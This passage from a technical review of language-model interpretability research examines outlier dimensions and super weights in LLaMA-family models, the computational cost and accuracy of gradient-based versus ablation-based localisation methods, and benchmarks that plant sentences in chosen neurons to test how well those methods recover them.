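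In both papers, the selected weights clustered in certain rows and columns of the matrices. The researchers then altered the rows and columns with the most selected weights and compared the effect with that of altering random ones. The table gives the perplexity after altering one row or column per matrix.

| Ranking | Where the weights were | LLaMA-2-7B: selected / random | LLaMA-2-13B: selected / random |
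|---|---|---|---|
| Least change in training | Attention and feed-forward | 15.3 / 6.46 | 8.27 / 5.94 |
| Weight times gradient | Attention and feed-forward | 848 / 6.48 | 5,218 / 5.86 |
| Weight times gradient | Attention only, hidden-state coordinates | 168 / 6.45 | 17.6 / 5.86 |

The experiment that produced the 848 removed a coordinate of the hidden state only in the feed-forward layers. In the attention matrices, it removed coordinates inside the attention heads, so the 848 only approximately measures the effect of one weight dimension. The bottom row of the table fits the definition better, though it leaves out the feed-forward layers. In both cases, removing the selected dimensions did far more damage than removing random ones.

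Zhang and colleagues used gradients and perturbation as two stages of one method. They selected dimensions by gradient score, then zeroed them, which confirmed that the score had identified important ones. The score also identified weights that could be removed without harm. In a test that removed individual weights instead of whole rows and columns, deleting the 3 per cent with the lowest scores left the 7B model's perplexity on Arabic unchanged at 6.77. Removing a random 3 per cent raised it to 7.90, and removing the top 3 per cent raised it to 127,208.

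### Dimensions 2100 and 4743

A dimension that matters in one layer may not matter in the next, so the Fudan researchers looked for dimensions that matter throughout the 13B model. They took each dimension they had already singled out and re-randomised it in every layer, in the two matrices that write to the hidden state. This changes about 760,000 weights, or 0.006 per cent of the model. Perturbing dimension 2100 or 4743 raised perplexity far more than perturbing any of the other three in the top five. Perturbing either of two randomly chosen dimensions, 2800 and 4200, made almost no difference, and 2800 lowered perplexity slightly, from 5.865 to 5.864.

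This check covered only a shortlist of the 5,120 dimensions, and two random dimensions are a small control. They show that most dimensions are probably not like 2100, but the check could easily have missed a third or a tenth special dimension.

The most striking result concerns a single weight. Before each attention and feed-forward part, LLaMA-2 rescales the hidden state $x$ to a standard size and multiplies each of its $n$ coordinates by a learned weight:

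$$\text{output}_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Each dimension has one such weight $w_i$ at each of these points. The researchers changed one weight at a time, just before the attention part of a layer, and measured perplexity on Chinese text. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.865 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2100, reset to 1 | 83,224 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2100, multiplied by 10 | 4,363 |
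| Layer 0, dimension 2100, either change | 5.866 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2800 or 4200, either change | 5.858 to 5.864 |

Resetting the weight to 1 returns it to its value before the model's original training. Neither this nor multiplying it by ten removes the weight. The reset did even more damage than the multiplication, so the trained value is probably well below 0.1, which would make the reset the larger increase. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found unusually large activations in dimensions like this one. The likeliest explanation is that the small trained weight scales down a very large value in the hidden state, and the reset lets that value into the layer at full size. The model would then have failed because the layer's input was too large, not because it had lost anything stored in the weight.

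One of the demonstrations does involve a fact. The intact model completes "Fudan University is located in" with "Shanghai". After the researchers multiplied the same weight by four, it produced "Tertian, ancis located tet tet at tete" and similar gibberish. It still answered "Shanghai" when they altered a random dimension instead. The missing answer is not evidence of where the model stored the university's location, because the model had lost the ability to write a sentence. A researcher who recorded only whether it said "Shanghai" would miss this and could conclude that the weight was responsible for the fact, since the random control passed.

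### How much is due to outliers

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found similar coordinates, which it called outlier dimensions, in six models of the BERT family. Disabling them seriously disrupted the model, although it altered less than 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. The paper attributed the effect to large scaling factors and biases that occur in the same dimension throughout the model, and reported that the effect emerges early in training. Four other models, including GPT-2, also had outlier dimensions, but the effect of disabling them varied.

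Zhang and colleagues at Fudan repeated the removals but left the two outliers intact (dimensions 1512 and 2533 in the 7B model), to test whether the rest of their ranking mattered. The unaltered model's perplexity is about 6.4.

| Weights zeroed in LLaMA-2-7B | Dimensions removed | Perplexity, outliers included | Perplexity, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward output | 1 | 848 | 27.3 |
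| Attention heads and feed-forward output | 5 | 48,002 | 44,730 |
| Attention, hidden-state coordinates | 1 | 168 | 9.6 |
| Attention, hidden-state coordinates | 5 | 4,260 | 688 |
| Feed-forward, hidden-state coordinates | 1 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Feed-forward, hidden-state coordinates | 5 | 114,726 | 9.9 |

They conclude that all dimensions of the core region are tightly interrelated, but the results support a narrower claim. In the feed-forward layers, almost all the damage came from the outliers. In attention, other dimensions mattered too, and removing five of them was enough to ruin the model. This is a problem for anyone hoping to locate facts this way, because most researchers look for them in the feed-forward layers, where the method mainly rediscovers two coordinates that everything depends on.

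### Super weights

A dimension may matter because of a single weight in it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, look for such "super weights" without using gradients. Each coordinate $y_j$ of a feed-forward layer's output is a sum of products $W_{jk}\,a_k$, one for each neuron $k$, where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $W_{jk}$ is its output weight for that coordinate. If one $a_k$ and one $y_j$ are both enormous in the same layer, $W_{jk}\,a_k$ probably supplies nearly all of $y_j$, which makes $W_{jk}$ a candidate super weight. One forward pass on one prompt is enough to find it. They then remove the weight and repeat the procedure until the enormous values are gone. Most models they examined had no more than three super weights.

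In Llama-7B, zeroing one super weight lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest of the other weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent. The super weight produces one huge activation, which stays in the hidden state through all the later layers. Restoring that activation after zeroing the weight recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

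The super weights that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B write to dimensions 2533 and 4743 respectively, both of which are outlier dimensions. The Fudan experiments re-randomised dimension 4743 in every layer, so they also overwrote the 13B model's super weight. Some of the damage from changing 760,000 weights may therefore come from one of them. Repeating the experiment with that weight left unchanged would show how much. Super weights can't explain all the damage, since none on the list writes to dimension 2100.

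A super weight is unlikely to store a particular fact, because it has much the same effect whatever the prompt. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in every passage. Deleting a super weight still makes particular answers disappear. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that deleting the super weight generally shifts predictions towards common words and punctuation, which would remove "cold" and "Paris" alike.

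Subramanian and colleagues also repeated the deletions. Performance, measured by perplexity, collapsed in all five models where they used the published coordinates. In five other models, they instead zeroed the largest weights in the second feed-forward matrices and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they used a weaker method to find the weights in those models, which may well have super weights that are not their largest ones.

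Their results for OLMo-7B suggest that knowledge can survive a perturbation that makes perplexity useless as a measure of it. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Although the model could no longer write, it still ranked the right option first on most questions.

### Damage that a model can repair

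Losing an ability when weights are removed does not prove that those weights held it. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent of weights in LLaMA-2-7B, which raised perplexity on English text to 4.2 million. They then trained the damaged model on Chinese. When training could change the zeroed weights, 2,000 Chinese samples brought English perplexity back to 14.4, close to its original level of about 14. When those weights were kept at zero, English perplexity was still 5,302 after 200,000 samples.

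The authors read this as evidence that the region encodes language ability shared across languages. But 2,000 samples of Chinese could hardly have taught the model English, so most of its English must have survived in the other weights, unusable until some shared machinery worked again. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal forum post, reports a similar result on a smaller scale, in which training a small patch to one row of OLMo-1B recovered about 93 per cent of the performance lost by deleting a super weight, without restoring the original weight. A single experiment of this kind is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion.

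An important weight isn't necessarily a good one to train, either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent. Training 4,096 random weights in the second feed-forward matrices instead raised it from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, but they ran the random version only once.

### Fragile weights outside any one dimension

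A model's most important weights do not have to be in the same row or column. Cui and Wang (2024) report in *Cherry on Top* that a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence in models of several families and sizes, while the vast majority have very little. Datta and colleagues' method, Weight-Adjusted Gradients, selects such weights individually using the weight-times-gradient score. In LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought performance close to zero on most of four tests of coding, arithmetic and common sense. Masking the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone did less damage. This supports using the product rather than either factor alone, but it does not show how the method compares with masking weights at random.

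Masking the lowest-scoring weights caused collapse, just as masking the highest-scoring weights did, even though their strongly negative scores predicted that masking them would lower the loss. The score evidently identified weights to which the model is very sensitive but predicted the wrong direction of the effect, perhaps because removal is too large a step for a first-order prediction or because the masked weights interact.

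Masking weights sometimes left the model fluent but wrong. One problem has Greg split 20 dollars equally with his three younger siblings. With 8,000 weights masked, Qwen3-4B repeated "Greg" endlessly under one version of the score. Under another, it wrote a fluent solution that divided the money by three, leaving Greg out. Most of the masked weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights tend to be in early ones, so the two searches probably find different weak points.

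Datta and colleagues also applied the score to single facts, but only to choose layers. They picked the feed-forward layer with the most high-scoring weights for a set of facts and edited it with a revised version of ROME. This raised Gemma3-12B's overall editing score from 0.751 to 0.810 on one dataset and from 0.576 to 0.621 on another, compared with choosing the layer by causal analysis. The choice made little difference for LLaMA3.2-3B, whose editing score changed by between −0.011 and +0.003 on four datasets. For unlearning, they updated only the 75 per cent of layers with the most sensitive weights, which worked somewhat better than updating every layer. They did not compare this with updating a random 75 per cent of layers.

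### Language and knowledge

Perplexity does not measure whether a model retains facts, so Zhao and colleagues in the Fudan group also compared versions of LLaMA-7B on four knowledge benchmarks. Two versions had received further training on 30 and 100 billion tokens of mostly Chinese text, which greatly improved their Chinese. But they scored about the same as the original on the three benchmarks with Chinese exam questions. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA-13B, with no extra Chinese training, beat the 100-billion-token version on all four. The paper suggests that knowledge may occupy a region separate from language.

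That claim about location is a guess, because in this part of the study the researchers compared differently trained models and did not perturb any of them to find where information is stored. A model can learn a language without learning the answers to exam questions even if it would store both in the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues came closer by removing weights tied to one language. For each language $l$, they took the set $S_l$ of the top 1 per cent of weights and discarded any that also appeared in another language's set:

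$$S_l^* = S_l - \bigcup_{l' \neq l} S_{l'}$$

Subtracting the shared weights gave a very different result. Zeroing the remaining Arabic weights raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to 135 and on Persian, which uses a similar script, from 6.5 to 43. Perplexity on Italian rose only from 14.9 to 16.4. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in English, fell from 42.5 to 39.3 per cent, and removing the Vietnamese weights had nearly the same effect.

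Removing the Arabic weights cut accuracy on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU from 25.6 to 1.5 per cent. This fall probably does not reflect a wholesale loss of knowledge. The accuracy figure excludes questions whose correct answer is "A", and removing the weights raised the average probability of "A" from 0.36 to 0.64. A model that always picked "A" would score zero on the remaining questions whatever it knew. The English exam also contains different questions from the Arabic one, so the modest fall in its score does not show that particular facts survived. Asking for the same facts in both languages would have tested that.

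### What it would take to isolate one fact

Researchers could apply the subtraction step to facts as well as languages. They would find the weights or dimensions that matter for "The capital of France is", then discard those that also matter for other facts or for ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, but they name knowledge as a direction for future work.

The measure would have to change too. Let $\Delta_d(f)$ be the rise in the loss on fact $f$ after perturbing dimension $d$, averaged over several wordings of the prompt. A selective effect is one that exceeds the average effect on $m$ control facts $f_1, \dots, f_m$:

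$$D_d(f) = \Delta_d(f) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_d(f_k)$$

If perturbing a dimension raises the loss by 10 for the fact about France's capital and by 10 for every control, $D$ is zero, even though the damage is large. If perturbing another dimension raises the loss by 2 for that fact and by 0.1 for the controls, $D$ is 1.9. The controls need to include other facts about France and the capitals of other countries. Otherwise, the experiment may find a dimension that affects facts about France or capitals in general, rather than this particular fact.

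The perturbation should start small, because a model producing "tet tet at tete" can no longer state any fact, so the effects on different facts can't be compared. Randomly chosen control dimensions should have activations about as large as those of the dimension being tested, since an ordinary dimension is not a fair comparison for an outlier. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of 5,120 dimensions, about 51 would look selective for France by chance. Choosing dimensions on some wordings of the prompt and testing them on others would remove many of these false positives.

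Even a careful experiment limited to rows and columns could miss a fact, because the fact may have a definite direction in the hidden state that does not line up with any of its thousands of coordinates. In a model like LLaMA-2, one can rotate the hidden state and adjust the matrices to match without changing any prediction, provided that one first absorbs the normalisation weights into the matrices after them. Information that was on one coordinate can then be spread over all of them. Yu and colleagues mention compression methods that use rotations to reduce outlier activations. Trained models do have a few special coordinates, such as dimension 2100, but training need not put knowledge about France on one of them.

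## How much computation does each approach need?

Computing one gradient gives a score for every weight in a model and takes about as much computation as three forward passes, whereas perturbation takes at least one forward pass for each change. The gap is very large when perturbing single weights but modest when perturbing whole weight dimensions. The gap in measured time is also smaller than the gap in the number of passes, because ablations run efficiently in batches.

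This section measures computation in units of one forward pass on one prompt. A backward pass takes about two units, because each matrix requires one multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass. One of these two gives the gradient with respect to the matrix's inputs, which is needed to continue into earlier layers, and the other gives the gradient with respect to the weights. Computing a gradient requires both a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about three units.

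### One fact in LLaMA-2-7B

LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, 4,096 hidden dimensions and 11,008 neurons per layer, for a total of 352,256 neurons. It has about 6.7 billion weights. The table shows the computation needed to search for one fact with one prompt. The times assume 20 units per second with no batching. This rate is an invented round number, useful only for comparing the rows.

| Procedure | Calculation | Units | Time |
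|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, for all weights and neurons | 1 + 2 | 3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, all layers scaled together | 20 × 3 | 60 | 3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 20 × 32 × 3 | 1,920 | 1.6 minutes |
| Zeroing each hidden dimension in all layers | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3.4 minutes |
| Zeroing each hidden dimension in each layer | 4,096 × 32 | 131,072 | 1.8 hours |
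| Zeroing each neuron | 11,008 × 32 | 352,256 | 4.9 hours |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 20 × 352,256 × 3 | 21 million | 12 days |
| Zeroing each weight | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 11 years |

The ablations also need one pass through the unaltered model. Testing every hidden dimension takes only about twice as much computation as layer-by-layer integrated gradients, but it gives 4,096 scores for very coarse changes instead of 352,256 scores for neurons. Integrated gradients for one neuron at a time is the least efficient method, since it takes 60 times as much computation as ablating each neuron to approximate the same result.

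A good implementation can use less computation than the table shows. Ablating a neuron in layer 20 leaves the first 19 layers unchanged, so a program that saves their outputs can start at layer 20. This roughly halves the computation needed to test every neuron. A search for neurons can also skip the gradient of the weights, so its backward pass takes one unit instead of two. Together, these savings reduce layer-by-layer integrated gradients from 1,920 units to about 660.

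FiNE scores neurons without a backward pass. In LLaMA-2-7B, computing every neuron's direct effect on the answer token takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, roughly 2 per cent of those in a forward pass on a ten-token prompt. *Precise Localization of Memories*, which introduced FiNE, claims that the method as a whole saves time and memory. But FiNE's editing step uses gradients and probably takes much longer than locating the neurons.

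### Paraphrases, many facts and batches

Using nine paraphrases per fact multiplies the computation in every row of the table by nine. For 1,000 facts with nine paraphrases each, the plain gradient takes 27,000 units, or 23 minutes at the assumed speed. Layer-by-layer integrated gradients takes 10 days, testing every hidden dimension takes 21 days, and testing every neuron takes five years. Storing a separate gradient for each fact is impractical because 1,000 gradients would fill more than 13 terabytes. Unlearning methods avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole forget set.

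Localisation can also take more computation than it saves. Tian and colleagues report that MemFlex, which trains only selected modules, cuts training time per step by 11.76 per cent. This excludes the localisation done before training, which takes five gradients per example. If localisation covers all the training examples and its gradients take as long as those in training, the saving makes up for it only after about 43 passes through the data (5 divided by 0.1176). Gradient ascent usually runs for only a few passes. Localising with a small sample of examples would reduce the number of passes needed, but speed is still not a strong reason to choose MemFlex.

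Batching, which means running several prompts through the model at once, doesn't change the amount of arithmetic but can save a lot of time. A graphics processor (GPU) working on one short prompt spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it needs to fetch them only once for a whole batch. Ablations can be batched by running many copies of the same prompt with a different neuron switched off in each, because zeroing a neuron's activation has the same effect as zeroing its output weights. Ablations of single output weights can also be batched, by subtracting each weight's contribution to one coordinate.

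Integrated gradients can also process several steps in one batch. In a 2018 test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a small digit classifier, 10 steps took 564 seconds and 100 steps took 1,083, less than twice as long. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its difference from the baseline took 14 seconds. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) timed ablation and integrated gradients on the input of an image classifier in *Captum*, a software library for explaining models. On one GPU, ablation took 140 seconds and integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 42. On eight GPUs, the times fell to 22 and 15 seconds, so ablation took about one and a half times as long as integrated gradients, down from more than three times.

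### Memory

The weights of LLaMA-2-7B take 13.5 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a gradient for every weight takes another 13.5. A backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass, which software normally discards when the model is only generating text. At a rough estimate of 85,000 stored numbers per token in each layer, the activations add about 50 megabytes for a ten-token prompt and 11 gigabytes for a batch of 2,000 tokens.

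The extra 13.5 gigabytes is often avoidable. Gradients for the activations of all 352,256 neurons over ten tokens take 7 megabytes, so a search for neurons needs little more memory than running the model normally. A search for weights can score the weights in each matrix as soon as the backward pass reaches it, save the highest scores and discard the gradient.

Perturbation needs as much memory as running the model normally, plus enough to undo the change. Undoing a change to one hidden dimension in all layers requires a copy of about 1.6 million weights, or 3 megabytes. Moving all the weights in a random direction can require much more, because the random numbers take up as much memory as the weights. MeZO, a 2023 method for training language models with forward passes alone, avoids this by storing only the seed of its random number generator. It regenerates the same numbers from the seed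 to push the weights one way, push them the opposite way, and then update them. It runs a forward pass after each push, and the difference in loss between the two passes sets the size and direction of the update.

MeZO does not make localisation cheap, however, because ranking individual weights this way would run into the noise described earlier.

### Attribution patching and what it misses

Much of the work on cost concerns activation patching, a close relative of ablation. Instead of setting an activation to zero, the researcher replaces it with its value on a contrasting prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient:

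$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is the activation on the contrasting prompt and $L$ is the loss. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that two forward passes and one backward pass, or about four units, give this estimate for all components at once. Exact patching would take 2.7 billion forward passes to test every neuron separately at each token position of a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

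Saturation can make the estimates miss important components, particularly in attention, where a position's weight barely responds to small changes once it is close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly after each replacement and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less than two extra forward passes in total.

The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the loss by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, average the absolute values of the resulting estimates and rescale slightly. In a 32-layer model, this raises the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.42, because the estimate is 10 when the later layer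 is blocked. This needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The full method, AtP*, therefore needs roughly 40 to 70 units of computation for a 32-layer model.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components, including those used to check candidates by exact patching. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than exhaustive patching and methods that patch components in groups, and AtP* needed fewer still. Correcting for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. A search that already uses nine paraphrases may therefore not need this correction.

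### Errors on factual prompts

Estimates for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, can be especially inaccurate on factual prompts. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was 42 to 69 per cent on factual prompts in five models, compared with 15 to 22 per cent on a task that required identifying which of two people receives something.

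Adding the curvature term from the Taylor series can reduce the error in the estimates. A Hessian-vector product gives this term without computing the full Hessian. The correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in a 410-million-parameter model, and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent on the task about people, but only from 53.2 to 50.5 per cent on factual prompts.

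Curvature may not be the only cause of the errors on factual prompts. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps its errors on these prompts were 32 to 64 per cent in the three models where Zhang and Wang tried it. Ten steps may be too few, or the estimates and the exact measurements may be based on slightly different changes to the model.

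Neurons were much easier, as long as the gradient was taken after the nonlinear function. In the two Pythia models, the median error was 4 to 6 per cent when the gradient was taken after the function and about 35 per cent when it was taken before.

### Measured times for neurons

Zhang and Wang estimate that running integrated gradients on one head at a time would take about 25 GPU-days per task in Llama-3.1-8B, which they call infeasible. With 1,024 heads and ten steps per head, it needs 10,240 gradients per prompt, or about 30,000 units. Exact patching of the same heads needs only 1,024 forward passes. In a later experiment on a similar model, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*) made 1,600 exact measurements in 14 seconds, in batches of 16. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads of that model would take about 10 seconds per prompt.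 The later experiment ran on a faster GPU, so the comparison is rough, but exact patching of every head looks quite practical at this size.

The same paper timed methods on the neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-9B, each of which has 14,336. The table gives the results for factual prompts. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects, so it isn't comparable with the error for the top five heads.

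| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, largest estimates measured exactly | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| Curvature correction for 256 neurons | 1.76 | 18.70 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 steps, for 256 neurons | 1.76 | 146.56 |
| GUIDED-AP, with 256 exact measurements | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0 | 53.43 |

Exact patching should take about 3,600 times as long as attribution patching, judging by the number of passes, but it took 191 times as long, probably in large part because of batching. Integrated gradients on 256 neurons took nearly three times as long as measuring all 14,336 exactly, so there is little reason to use it one neuron at a time.

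Exact patching is still slow for a large search. If the other layers take as long as the three tested, patching all 42 takes about 37 minutes for one prompt, and 26 days for 1,000 facts with one prompt each.

### Screening with gradients and confirming by ablation

The usual compromise is to score everything with a gradient and then ablate or patch only the highest-scoring candidates, as the Fudan researchers did for weight dimensions. For one prompt in LLaMA-2-7B, a gradient and 256 ablations take 259 units of computation, compared with 352,256 for ablating every neuron. Adding 256 random neurons as a control brings the total to 515 units, which still takes less than a minute at the assumed speed.

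Ablating the shortlisted components reveals false positives, but it cannot recover a component that the gradient ranking excluded. In Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 example, on the task about people, one head ranked 7th by its true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist of the top 20 heads would have missed it.

They propose a reliability score to flag such cases, equal to the size of the curvature correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose error exceeded 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. They then apply the correction only to flagged components to save computation, but computing the score already requires the correction, which limits the saving. The score seems more useful for choosing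 extra candidates for exact ablation.

GUIDED-AP uses some of its exact measurements to correct its estimates for the neurons it doesn't measure. In each layer, it measures 64 neurons spread evenly over the gradient ranking, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds this median to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. The correction works because many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Taking the median from the highest-ranked neurons instead increased the overall error in eight of nine settings, so the accuracy of the estimates on a shortlist is a poor guide to their accuracy elsewhere.

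However, the simpler method was already good enough for finding the most important neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects with or without the correction. GUIDED-AP mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects, which matter more for adding up those effects than for finding a few neurons to edit.

Another safeguard is to patch random groups of the components left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues compare the average effect of patching groups with and without a given component, and use the difference to set a statistical upper limit on the effects the shortlist could have missed. Each forward pass provides evidence about every remaining component, though the method assumes that effects are roughly additive.

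When neurons' effects are not additive, switching off random groups can reveal effects that single ablations miss. In the earlier example of two neurons that can each supply "Paris" alone, switching off either one has no effect. If each neuron has a 10 per cent chance of being in a group, then on average 10 per cent of the groups containing the first neuron also contain the second, and switching off both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Groups containing the first neuron therefore lower the output by 0.1 on average, while groups without it have no effect. This difference is small, so detecting it takes many trials.

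## Which methods recover information whose location is known?

When researchers plant a sentence in chosen neurons, learned masks are the best way to find those neurons. A learned mask is trained with gradients to identify which neurons can be switched off together without losing the sentence. Integrated gradients and switching off neurons one at a time are the next best methods, and work about equally well. Picking the most active neurons works least well, but still far better than chance. When the information is in single weights scattered through the model, the unlearning methods tested so far change those weights barely more than they change any others.

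### Agreement is not accuracy

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where a fact is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to treat an established method's top neurons as the right answer and score a new method by how many of them it finds. That score measures how far the new method agrees with the old one, and both may be wrong.

In the earlier example, where either of two neurons can supply "Paris" on its own, the plain gradient and single ablations agree perfectly, but both fail to identify the neurons.

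A weaker kind of test checks whether a method behaves as a correct one would. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, propose three such criteria:

- Consistency: different wordings of the same fact should lead to the same weights.
- Relevance: a fact and a longer chain that contains it should lead to similar weights. For example, "Soppressata was created in the country of" should resemble "The capital city of the country where Soppressata was created is".
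- Unbiasedness: a string of random words contains no fact, so the scores it gives to different weights should be more uniform.

They measure the first two by overlap. Let $S$ be the average share of selected weights that two related prompts have in common, and $S_{\text{all}}$ the share that a prompt has in common with the typical selection over the whole dataset. The score is

$$\text{RSim} = \max\left(\frac{S - S_{\text{all}}}{1 - S_{\text{all}}},\, 0\right)$$

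If three wordings share 60 per cent of their weights, but any prompt shares 50 per cent with the typical selection, the score is only 0.2. Subtracting the typical overlap is sensible because a method that returned the same neurons for every prompt would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

A method can still pass all three tests without locating any knowledge. Suppose a program ignores the model, looks up the subject's name and returns an arbitrary set of weights assigned to that name. It would score almost perfectly on KLoB, because it returns the same set for every wording about Soppressata and for the longer chain, and it scores every weight equally for random words, which contain no subject.

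The third criterion also compares the raw spread of the scores, which depends on their size, so a method could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to where the information is stored. Random words tend to produce large gradients because the model gives them low probability, and this alone could make a method that ranks weights by gradient size fail. Integrated gradients on the probability of the last word would probably pass, because that probability is close to zero and the scores have to add up to the change in it.

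Ju and colleagues built about 49,000 test examples but published no scores for any method. They also derived their criteria from the assumption that each fact is stored in a small part of the model, so a poor score could mean either that the method works badly or that the assumption is false. Planting information at a known location avoids this ambiguity, at least in principle.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

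The most direct comparison is in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), which introduces two tests, only one of which uses information whose location is known. That test, INJ, uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were all trained on older text, so they could not have seen these sentences.

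For each sentence, the researchers take a fresh copy of the model and choose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of its feed-forward neurons at random. They train only the output weights of those neurons until the loss on the sentence falls below 0.05, which means an average probability of about 95 per cent for each correct token. The model can then recite the rest of the sentence when given the first token.

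A localisation method takes the altered model and the sentence, and returns a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer. Its score is recall, the share of the planted neurons that it found. Recall can be much higher than precision, the share of the returned neurons that were planted. In a model the size of GPT2-XL, which has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, planting information in 0.1 per cent of them uses about 307. A method that returns 0.5 per cent returns 1,536 neurons. If its recall is 80 per cent, it has found 246 of the planted neurons, and its precision is 16 per cent. Even with perfect recall, its precision could not exceed 20 per cent, because it returns five times as many neurons as were planted.

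### The five methods

Zero-Out, the simplest form of the perturbation method, switches off one neuron at a time and ranks neurons by how much worse the model then does on the sentence.

Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the sentence, and takes no account of which tokens they favour.

Integrated gradients scores neurons as in the search for knowledge neurons, with the scores averaged over the tokens of the sentence. (The formula in the paper scales all the neurons in a layer together, which fits the reading of the knowledge-neuron method that its running times suggested.)

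The other two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on pruning. Both attach an adjustable multiplier $m_i$ to every neuron, freeze the model's own weights, and learn the multipliers by gradient descent on

$$\ell(x; m) + \lambda\, R(m)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the target sentence and $R$ is a penalty for leaving neurons switched on. The multipliers of neurons not needed for the sentence shrink towards zero, and the method selects the neurons with the highest multipliers.

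In Slimming, the penalty is the sum of the multipliers' sizes, so it pushes down the useful ones as well as the useless ones. Hard Concrete comes closer to counting how many neurons are on. It replaces each multiplier with a random gate,

$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \log m_i\right)\right)$$

where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn again at each training step. A small $\beta$ makes the gate nearly always close to 0 or 1. It is above one half when $u_i$ exceeds $1/(1+m_i)$, which happens with probability $m_i/(1+m_i)$. If $m_i$ is 3, the gate is mostly open three times in four. This probability equals $\sigma(\log m_i)$, the score that Hard Concrete gives the neuron. Training therefore tries out thousands of random combinations of neurons and raises the odds for those that the sentence needs.

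Learned masks use both gradients and perturbation. If all the multipliers start at 1, the first gradient for each is the neuron's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, which is also the score that a single backward pass gives for zeroing the neuron. Training then turns some neurons down and recalculates the gradients in the altered model, so unlike a one-off ranking, each later step accounts for the neurons already turned down.

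### How many planted neurons they found

All five methods greatly outperformed random guessing, which on average finds 0.5 per cent of the planted neurons when it selects 0.5 per cent of the model's neurons. Slimming and Hard Concrete substantially outperformed the other three in every setting. When the sentence was planted in 0.1 per cent of the neurons and Hard Concrete selected 0.5 per cent, it found more than 80 per cent of the planted neurons in three of the four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Zero-Out and integrated gradients performed about equally and usually beat Activations.

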